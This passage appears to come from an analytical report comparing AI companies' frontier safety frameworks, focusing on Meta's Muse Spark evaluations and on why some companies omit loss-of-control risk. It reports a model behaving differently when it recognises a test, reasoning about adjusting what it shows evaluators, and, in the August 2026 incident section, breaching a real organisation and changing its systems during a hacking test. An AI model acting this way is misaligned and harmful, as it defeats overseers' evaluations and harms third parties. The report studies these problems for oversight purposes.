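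Meta had a loss-of-control threshold in April 2026 and Amazon had none in July 2025, but both companies found unwanted behaviour that their thresholds did not measure. Meta's testing was far more useful to outsiders than Amazon's, because anyone who disagrees with Meta's rating of "moderate or lower" can see which results the company gave little weight to and argue that they deserved more.

Meta's public announcement was simpler, stating that its evaluations "confirm" that Muse Spark lacks the autonomy needed to pose these risks. The full report also covers what the model tends to do, and concedes that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible.

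### Models that recognise a test

Apollo found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. The model often wrote in its reasoning that it was behaving honestly because it was being tested, so Apollo could not tell how honest it would be in ordinary use. Meta then investigated and found signs that awareness of being tested had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three measured dangerous capabilities or affected the decision to release the model.

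Harmful behaviour on Agentic Misalignment fell from 47.7% to 1.1% in July, but Meta reported that Muse Spark 1.1 mentioned being tested in about 79% of those trials and that its behaviour differed significantly when it did. The report adds that the rate of harm was only about 4% even when the model was aware of being tested.

Those figures are inconsistent. If the model was aware of being tested in 79% of trials and did harm in 4% of those, the aware trials alone would give an overall rate of about 3.2% (0.79 × 4%), nearly three times the reported total. The 4% makes more sense as the rate for trials in which the model did not mention a test. Those trials would contribute about 0.8 percentage points (0.21 × 4%), and the aware trials would contribute the remaining 0.3.

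On this reading, Muse Spark 1.1 misbehaved around 12 times as often when it showed no sign of recognising the test. Meta may have averaged its figures in a way that explains the discrepancy, and 4% would still be much better than 47.7%. But 4% would be closer to the rate in ordinary use than 1.1%. The rate in ordinary use could be higher still, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

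The pressure tests were broadly consistent with this. Under the strongest pressure, Muse Spark 1.1 reasoned about how to limit or adjust what it showed in 30.1% of cases, compared with 15.2% for the April model. The 30.1% figure comes from a variant that Meta had not trained to refuse requests, so the two aren't strictly comparable. After reasoning this way, the model usually answered normally. Meta was reassured by this and because the model mentioned being tested only about 2.2% of the time in ordinary tests for dangerous capabilities.

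### Effects on releases

Meta's thresholds for weapons affected how it released these models. It rated Muse Spark as high risk for chemical and biological weapons, so it had to add safeguards before release. In July it could not rule out a high rating for cyberattack, so it added safeguards for that too.

The thresholds for loss of control had a smaller effect, and no published loss-of-control result required a safeguard or stopped a release. In June, Meta kept its ratings unchanged for Muse Spark Contemplating, a version that coordinates several agents. When Muse Spark 1.1 later exceeded the level for software tasks, Meta ran further tests of the model's autonomy, found that it could not reliably sustain AI research, and kept the rating at "moderate or lower". A two-stage framework should work this way, and a company without the threshold might not have run the extra tests.

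It is unclear whether a stricter threshold would have changed anything. If Meta had set its limit for Agentic Misalignment at 40%, Muse Spark would have failed in April. Meta might have delayed the model, or, since the limit was only one piece of evidence, released it anyway on the argument that a chatbot with few tools could do little harm. The April model met the actual limit, but the score had still fallen to 1.1% by July, so Meta evidently had other reasons to improve it. One may have been that Meta was about to offer the model to outside developers, who could build agents with it.

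### The break-in that Meta disclosed

On 5 August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real organisation during a test of its hacking ability. Meta did not name the model, but The Information identified it as Muse Spark 1.1, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026). A Meta spokesperson said that a misconfiguration by Irregular, the company running the test, had "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet".

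The model then exploited a vulnerability in the other organisation's service. Financial Express' *How Meta’s AI breached a real-world corporate network*, citing The Information, reports that the model also made unauthorised changes to an internal system. Meta, which said Irregular had notified it immediately, promised a full explanation once it had established the facts.

Irregular played down the model's part in the incident. It told Bloomberg that the incidents involving its tests "did not involve a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", according to Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*. Two days after the disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, calling the same events an autonomous attack and part of "an alarming pattern of malicious behavior" that also included models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

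Irregular's mistake explains how the model got online, but not why it attacked an organisation unrelated to the test. The model may have mistaken the organisation for part of the exercise. According to Financial Express, this happened in one of Anthropic's cases, where the invented target had the same name as a real company. If Meta's model did the same, it was following its instructions, and "malicious" is the wrong word. If it knew that the target was real and carried on, the incident is much stronger evidence of misalignment. Either way, the model did something its developers did not intend.

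Safeguards against misuse would have done little to prevent this. Suppose testers ask Larch to break into the practice network of a fictional hospital, but someone has left it connected to the internet. Larch finds a real hospital with the same name and attacks it. A filter on malicious requests doesn't help, because the testers want an intrusion. The testers would need to block the internet connection, keep a list of permitted targets that Larch can't change, and have a monitor that can halt the test.

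The incident also exposes a weakness in capability tests. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 had solved 92.9% of the exercises in Cybench, a standard set of capture-the-flag problems, but under 1% of those in two harder tests, ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench. Despite those low scores, it could still break into a real organisation. If Irregular is right that the attack was unsophisticated, the target was probably easy to breach. Thresholds based on well-protected networks are a poor guide to the risk for easy targets, and a model that attacks the wrong organisation may well hit an easy target.

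### Which clauses would have applied

The cybersecurity domain of Meta's 2025 framework would have come closest to covering this break-in, but it fitted badly. Its scenarios involved a threat actor using the model, and here the only people involved were testers. The model also had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, but rival models had carried out similar break-ins, and a single breach of an unnamed organisation was not a catastrophe. The framework's introduction mentioned "development", which would include testing, but no threshold depended on it.

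The 2026 framework fits somewhat better because it doesn't always require a threat actor and sets a lower standard, that the model contributes substantially. Meta had already been unable to rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 met this standard for cyberattack. But the safeguards Meta described in July were mainly refusals and user monitoring, which are designed to stop people from misusing a released model. Testers often have to reduce a model's refusals to measure its hacking ability, and the senator assumed in the letter that Meta had done so.

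The framework's section on loss of control would not clearly have applied, because a model that gets online through a misconfigured network hasn't caused testing or monitoring to fail. It would be relevant if the model had hidden the attack from a monitor, or if such incidents became so common that companies could no longer test hacking ability safely. Meta's definition also requires that people cannot feasibly regain control, but Irregular presumably just ended the test.

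The breach was therefore too small, and too much the testers' own fault, for either framework to cover it properly. That may be reasonable for documents about catastrophes, but aviation regulators investigate near misses because the same faults can later cause a crash, and a framework could require a company to investigate its own. The White House accord, which Zuckerberg signed eight weeks later, fits the incident better because it covers unintended hacking.

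In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester asked whether the company expected more capable models to acquire resources, copy their own weights or resist being shut down. The office also asked for the results of any tests for such behaviour on the model involved, and requested a reply by 7 September. Meta had published Apollo's self-copying result for the earlier Muse Spark in April, in a section on emerging risks, but its July report on Muse Spark 1.1 has no such section.

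## Comparing explanations across companies

In spring 2025, five of the twelve companies with published frameworks named misalignment or loss of control as a risk: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Naver. Seven did not, including Microsoft, Amazon and Magic, which tracked only a proxy. At least six explanations for the difference are plausible. Each predicts which companies would name the risk, so comparing the twelve gives a rough test of the explanations.

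OpenAI is one of the five because of version 2 of its framework, published in April 2025. A month earlier, it would have been grouped with Microsoft and Amazon.

### The twelve companies in spring 2025

| Company | Named the risk | Large alignment research programme | Among the five most capable | Main business | Weights of its best released model | Forum member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | AI models | Closed | Yes |
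| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | AI models | Closed | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Advertising and cloud (Google) | Closed | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | No | Yes | AI models | Closed | No |
| Naver | Yes | No | No | Internet services and cloud | Closed | No |
| Meta | No | No | Yes | Social networks | Public | Yes |
| Microsoft | No | No | No | Software and cloud | Public | Yes |
| Amazon | No | No | No | Retail and cloud | Closed | Yes |
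| Nvidia | No | No | No | Chips | Public | No |
| G42 | No | No | No | AI services and cloud | Public | No |
| Cohere | No | No | No | AI models for businesses | Public, non-commercial use | No |
| Magic | No | No | No | Coding models | Closed | No |

Several of these entries are judgement calls. For research, Delaney and Guest (*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They did not examine the other nine companies, so their count can't show that those companies published less. In its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with "world-leading alignment research" and told Meta to invest much more in technical safety research, which gives some support to the idea that the other nine published less.

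The five most capable are the companies that Stelling and colleagues place at the frontier. "Forum" is the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

The column on weights is the most debatable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) covers only five of the twelve companies, and of those only Meta had made a frontier model's weights public. Google and xAI had released the weights of weaker models. Microsoft, Nvidia, G42 and Cohere had published weights for their own language models, but none of these were leading models, and Microsoft's customers mostly used OpenAI's closed models.

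### Alignment research and model strength

A company that employs people to study misalignment has staff who can write a threat model for it and design the tests. If this explains why some frameworks include misalignment and others omit it, we would expect companies with large alignment research programmes to name the risk and other companies to leave it out.

| | Named the risk | Did not name it | Total |
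|---|---|---|---|
| Large alignment research programme | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| No such programme | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 5 | 7 | 12 |

The prediction is right for ten of the twelve companies, which is better than expected by chance, though not by a wide margin. Guessing that no company named the risk would be right for seven. Of the 220 ways to pick three companies out of twelve, 10 include only companies that named the risk, so three companies chosen at random would fit this well about 4.5% of the time.

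Naver and xAI are the exceptions. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that only three of seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. xAI, one of the other four, had already published a framework with loss of control as a main category, so a company can evidently include that category without much research behind it.

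The result also depends on what counts as alignment research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) drew on 1,178 safety and reliability papers from six universities and five companies, including Meta and Microsoft. Its definition of alignment includes fine-tuning and training on human feedback, which nearly every developer does. Amazon also funds academic work on alignment techniques and lists its AGI SF Lab among its investments in safety research.

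If Meta and Microsoft count as research companies, three of the five companies with research named the risk, as did two of the seven without. Chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable 31% of the time. Adding Amazon raises the figure to 50%, which leaves the explanation without support. The narrow definition, which counts only work on models that pursue aims of their own, seems right for this question. But it also gives the strongest support for the explanation, and anyone choosing it already knows that it does.

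Model capability fits the data equally well. Companies with the most capable models are nearest to the danger, so they have more reason to plan for it. Four of the top five companies by capability named the risk, and only one of the other seven did, so this explanation also fits ten of the twelve companies. The exceptions are Meta and Naver. The probability of a fit at least this good by chance is also the same, 36 in 792, or 4.5%.

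The capability and research explanations are hard to distinguish because every company with a large alignment programme also had one of the strongest models. Only xAI and Meta had strong models without such a programme. xAI named misalignment risk, which fits the capability explanation, but Meta omitted it, which fits the research explanation.

Alignment research and a framework's coverage of misalignment may both result from worry about the risk, rather than one causing the other. People who worry about misalignment may found or join a company for that reason, hire alignment researchers and write the risk into the framework. OpenAI fits this explanation slightly better than the simpler one, that research leads companies to include the risk. The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI in 2025 to "Rebuild lost safety team capacity", yet OpenAI had published its most detailed treatment of misalignment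 so far that April.

### Business model and release policy

A company that rents out computers or sells chips supplies tools, and its customers decide how to use them. Its legal and security teams already spend their time on customers who abuse the service. Such a company might well see AI risk as customer misuse and overlook risks from the model's own behavior.

Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and G42 fit the explanation that companies selling cloud services or chips omit misalignment risk. Google and Naver also sell cloud services, but their frameworks cover the risk. Meta, Cohere and Magic sell neither cloud services nor chips, yet their frameworks omit it. The explanation correctly predicts seven of the twelve cases, no better than guessing that every company omitted the risk.

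Google might be a special case because its framework comes from its AI laboratory, not its cloud division. The Future of Life Institute recommended better coordination between Google DeepMind's safety team and Google's policy team, which suggests that the two worked somewhat separately. The differences between companies may depend on which department writes the framework, but this is hard to test because the companies have said little about who drafted theirs.

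The explanation based on open weights is more specific. A developer that publishes its models' weights might leave misalignment out of its framework to avoid promising control it will not have. Most plans for controlling a misaligned model involve monitoring it and being able to switch it off. If Larch's developer publishes the weights, the hospital can run Larch on its own servers, where the developer can't monitor it or switch it off.

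None of the five companies with public weights named misalignment risk. All of the seven with closed weights did except Amazon and Magic. Predicting that companies omit the risk if their weights are public and name it if they are closed is therefore also right for ten of the twelve companies. If only Meta counts as open, because only Meta released the weights of a frontier model, the prediction is right for six.

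Open release doesn't easily explain why Meta's first framework omitted misalignment risk. If Meta was avoiding promises it couldn't keep after publishing a model's weights, it should also have been wary of biological weapons and cyberattack, which the framework covered. Publishing weights weakens a developer's control over those risks too. In the 2025 index, reviewers criticised Meta because anyone with the weights can remove a model's safety protections through further training.

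*Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes Meta as the most consistent supporter of open weights among major American developers, and OpenAI as a more recent supporter. In 2025, OpenAI planned to release an open-weight model, said it would test the model against its *Preparedness Framework*, and then delayed the release over safety concerns. A company can therefore plan an open release while its framework names misalignment as a risk, though one open model is a smaller commitment than Meta's whole strategy.

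The open-weight explanation would be easier to test if more open-weight developers had published frameworks. Zhipu, which also makes its frontier weights public, signed the Seoul commitments but did not publish a framework. DeepSeek did not sign the commitments or publish a framework.

### Leaders' beliefs and shared advice

The explanation based on leaders' beliefs fits the best-known companies. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk had warned about AI for years before founding xAI, which would explain why xAI had the misalignment heading without the research. Meta's chief AI scientist dismissed such fears, and Meta revised its framework after its AI leadership changed.

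Microsoft is the counterexample. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the same 2023 statement, but Microsoft still left loss of control out of its first framework. Naver, G42 and Magic have no comparable record of what their leaders thought before the companies published their frameworks. Inferring the leaders' beliefs from the frameworks would make the explanation impossible to test.

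Shared advice is an easier explanation to check, because companies that took their lists of risks from the same advisers should have similar lists. One such adviser is METR, which introduced the idea of a framework and, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), played a crucial part in popularising it. Another is the Frontier Model Forum, which brings its members together to compare methods.

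Neither membership in the Frontier Model Forum nor outside help explains which companies left misalignment risk out of their frameworks. Three of the Forum's six members named the risk, as did two of the six non-members. Amazon, a Forum member, thanked METR for feedback, but its framework has no threshold for a model that acts on its own. G42 had help from both METR and SaferAI, and its framework covered less than Amazon's.

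The similarities between the companies' frameworks were mostly structural. METR's March 2025 comparison covers nine common elements, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting deployment. None of the nine is a specific risk, so a company could adopt them all and still consider only human attackers. The guidance Amazon cites from a Forum brief is also about method, namely how to define an uplift study and how to test safeguards.

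The Frontier Model Forum eventually described a consensus on risks in its June 2025 taxonomy report, part of the series *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. The report lists three domains: CBRN weapons, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour, which includes AI systems that act in ways that "conflict with human intentions or values". But it says only that every member's framework covers "two or more" of the three. A stricter description would have excluded Meta, whose framework covered only the first two. Meta added autonomous behaviour ten months later.

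### First editions and revisions

Besides the six explanations, how early a company had a framework also correctly predicts, for ten of the twelve companies, whether it named misalignment risk. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic and Naver all had a framework by the end of 2024, and four of them named the risk in spring 2025. The other seven companies published their first frameworks in 2025, mostly around the Paris deadline, and only xAI among them named it.

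In the first editions of their frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind addressed misalignment indirectly or through a proxy such as autonomy. Only Naver and xAI named loss of control in their first editions. Bengio and colleagues note that several developers added sections on misalignment or autonomous replication when they updated their frameworks in 2025. Microsoft and Meta made similar changes in 2026.

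Perhaps most companies start with weapons and cyberattacks, for which they can borrow methods and experts, and add misalignment when they revise their frameworks. If so, Meta left out misalignment mainly because it started late. It agreed to write a framework in May 2024, when Anthropic had already been revising its own ideas for eight months.

Revising a framework doesn't explain what a company adds to it, though. Microsoft and Meta both revised theirs with new laws in mind. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced individual promises from one version of each framework to the next and found 57 additions in Meta's revision, the most of any, compared with 8 in Microsoft's. Nvidia's framework took effect in August 2025, after other companies had been publishing theirs for two years, and still omitted misalignment risk.

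### Why twelve companies are not enough

| Explanation | Correct predictions (out of 12) | Companies that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Own alignment research | 10 | Naver, xAI |
| Most capable models | 10 | Meta, Naver |
| Cloud or hardware business | 7 | Google, Naver, Meta, Cohere, Magic |
| Public weights | 10, or 6 if only Meta counts | Amazon, Magic |
| Leaders' beliefs | Too little evidence to score | Microsoft |
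| Forum membership | 7 | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI |
| Framework before 2025 | 10 | Magic, xAI |

Four explanations tie at ten because of the same few companies, and they can't all be the main cause. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have every trait that predicts coverage, except that Google isn't independent of the cloud business. Their coverage of misalignment therefore makes all four explanations look good, whatever the real reason for it.

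A good fit could also be due to chance. If six unrelated traits each had a 1 in 22 (4.5%) chance of fitting this well, at least one would do so about 24% of the time (1 − (21/22)⁶). These traits are related, so the true figure is different, but a single 4.5% result is weaker evidence when several traits have been tried.

The best evidence would come from two companies that are alike in every way but one. The six scorable traits allow 64 combinations, and the twelve companies cover ten of them. Eight pairs of companies differ in just one trait. Microsoft and Amazon, for instance, differ only in whether they published model weights, and neither named the risk. In seven of the eight pairs, both companies made the same choice about whether to name it.

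Naver and Magic are the exception. In this coding they differ only in that Naver sells cloud services, yet Naver named the risk and Magic did not, which is the opposite of what the business explanation predicts. No two companies differ only in research, only in model strength or only in how early they started, the traits that matter most. The yes-or-no coding also leaves out other differences, such as those between Naver and Magic, which are very different in size, country and product.

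*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that two Chinese organizations outside the group, the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI, published a framework with detailed thresholds for loss of control in July 2025. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. This was the framework's first edition, so an early start was not necessary for covering loss of control. Official Chinese guidance, in draft since September 2024, already listed loss of human control among the risks of AI, which suggests that governments can influence what frameworks cover without the European or Californian rules. However, the two organizations offered their framework as a model for other developers, and a non-profit gives up less by proposing limits than a company does by accepting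 them.

Zhang and colleagues also mention reports that DeepSeek tested its models for self-replication without publishing the results. If these reports are accurate, a company with no framework tested for a risk that Meta's first framework omitted. Published frameworks show what companies were willing to promise, and their reasons for making promises may differ from their reasons for being concerned about a risk.

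### Theories of how companies choose risks

In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026), the risk scholar Andrew Maynard compares safety and compliance documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. He proposes a general account in which four filters determine which risks remain in a framework a company writes for itself: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. A risk that fails them becomes an "orphan", which people can see but no framework covers.

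Maynard's main example is persuasion. In December 2023, OpenAI tracked it as one of four risk categories, with its own scale from low to critical. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped it because it didn't fit the revised framework's criteria. The company planned to handle persuasion through usage policies and investigations instead, without published thresholds. In May 2026, OpenAI included much the same risk, now called "harmful manipulation", in the document it wrote to meet its legal obligations. Maynard sees little sign that the danger had suddenly grown in between, but regulators had begun to influence the list.

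Loss of control would do badly on most of these filters. It is severe, but testers can't measure a model's aims, and an outside auditor would have trouble checking a company's claims about them. A promise to halt would also put a company at a serious disadvantage if its rivals had made no such promise. Maynard's account therefore explains fairly well why companies would want to leave the risk out.

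The four filters are less good at explaining why five companies included misalignment risk. Misalignment is just as hard to measure at OpenAI as at Meta. Competitive cost probably varies most between companies, but not in a way that explains which ones included the risk. A promise to halt at a very high level of ability costs least for a company whose models are nowhere near it. Cohere could have named loss of control at almost no cost but didn't, while Anthropic and OpenAI included it despite having much more to lose.

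Companies also differed in which risks they omitted. Nvidia listed persuasion and manipulation but left out loss of control, while Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework did the reverse. Industry-wide filters alone should have removed the same risks from every framework, so something particular to each company must also have mattered.

Maynard uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects and those regulators select for it. Microsoft has closed its gap with the EU code since 2025, at least in its headings, and Meta has narrowed its own. The measure helps identify omitted risks, but by itself it can't show whether the company or the regulator chose badly.

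Sociologists have another theory about why organisations in the same field grow alike. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell called the process isomorphism and gave three causes: pressure from governments and others with power, imitation when organisations are unsure what to do, and the shared training of professionals. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) applies the idea to Anthropic, arguing that the company borrowed the word "constitution" from established institutions to make a training method seem legitimate.

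Imitation explains the form of safety frameworks better than their scope. The late frameworks have much the same structure as the early ones. But the early frameworks all tracked some form of autonomy or loss of control, and Meta, G42, Cohere and Nvidia left this out, which they would not have done if they had simply imitated the leaders.

Shared professional training among the people who write frameworks may explain more. The Frontier Model Forum says that frameworks pay more attention to misuse than risk management in other industries does, and that aviation is more concerned with unintentional failures. An aviation engineer asked about Larch would first ask how it might fail on an ordinary night, while a security specialist would ask who might attack the hospital. Nobody has published evidence on whether security specialists wrote most of the late frameworks.

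### Omission as a division of labour

One can defend the omissions as sensible specialisation. Six of the seven companies that omitted the risk were outside the five with the most capable models. The worst forms of misalignment would probably appear first in the strongest models, and the companies that build those models employ most of the people who know how to detect it. A smaller developer that wrote its own threshold for deception might only produce another section with no substance.

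Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring voluntary commitments to what each company does. They examined the commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, and found that companies with very different roles in the supply chain had made the same promises. Some of these made little sense for the companies involved. For example, companies that largely do not develop models promised to secure model weights. On that principle of tailoring, Cohere should worry about its business customers and Nvidia about its chips and software, and neither needs a plan for a model that sabotages frontier research.

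Suppose Larch's developer is a small company that adapted a model from a frontier laboratory. The laboratory tests the original model for deception, and the small company checks that Larch has narrow permissions at the hospital and can't edit its own logs. The hospital is safer than if both had attempted everything, because each does what it is good at.

Dividing the labour works only if each company knows what the other is doing. If a small company retrains a model after a laboratory has tested it, nobody has tested the version that a hospital uses. A real division of labour would have left evidence, such as a sentence in Cohere's or Amazon's framework saying which risks it relied on other developers to handle. Cohere came close when it described how other companies set thresholds for autonomy, but it didn't say that it depended on their work.

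The division-of-labour defence also fails for Meta, which had one of the five most capable models and released its weights publicly. Nobody was better placed to test the model before release, and the release was irreversible. If companies were to divide the work by capability, this testing was Meta's responsibility.

### Omission as avoidance

The other view is that companies left out the risk because naming it would have been inconvenient. Voluntary commitments allowed them to do so. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that under these commitments, the laboratories define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standards and set the scope of their own policies. A company that sets no threshold for misalignment can't breach one. Such a threshold could also halt the company's work, because there is no proven safeguard against misalignment.

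Most of the seven companies cannot convincingly claim that they were unaware of misalignment risk. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and Nvidia all signed the White House commitments in 2023. They promised to test models for several kinds of risk, including what Wang and colleagues summarise as "autonomous system control". That phrase is vague and could refer to AI that operates machinery, but it should at least have prompted the companies to ask what a model might do on its own. By the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown publicly that their testing covered every area on the list.

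Some evidence suggests that companies present their frameworks selectively. Zhu found that companies' own accounts of their revisions failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened or removed a commitment, and 52% of those that strengthened one. Sociologists call this pattern decoupling, in which an organisation displays a formal structure that doesn't match what it does. A company that doesn't mention weakening its commitments might also leave out risks it would rather not address.

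However, this evidence doesn't single out the companies that omitted misalignment. By Zhu's stricter measure, the accounts failed to identify 67% of the changes in both Meta's 2026 revision and Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to 3.0. Zhu warns against inferring motives from such figures. The figures also rest largely on coding by AI models, and Zhu was the only human who checked it.

A less sinister possible explanation is structural secrecy, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how specialists in a large organisation each see their own part of a problem while nobody sees the whole. She used it to explain the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. It fits Amazon well, since the company's researchers warned of covert sabotage but its framework included no such warning. The people who understood the risk may never have met the people who drafted the policy, in which case nobody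 need have left it out deliberately.

Avoidance is a more plausible explanation for Meta, which had the money, the models and a published method for adding risks. But a company whose senior scientist thought the danger was imaginary would have left out misalignment risk in good faith, and its framework would look the same. Evidence that someone deleted a section on loss of control from an early draft would suggest avoidance.
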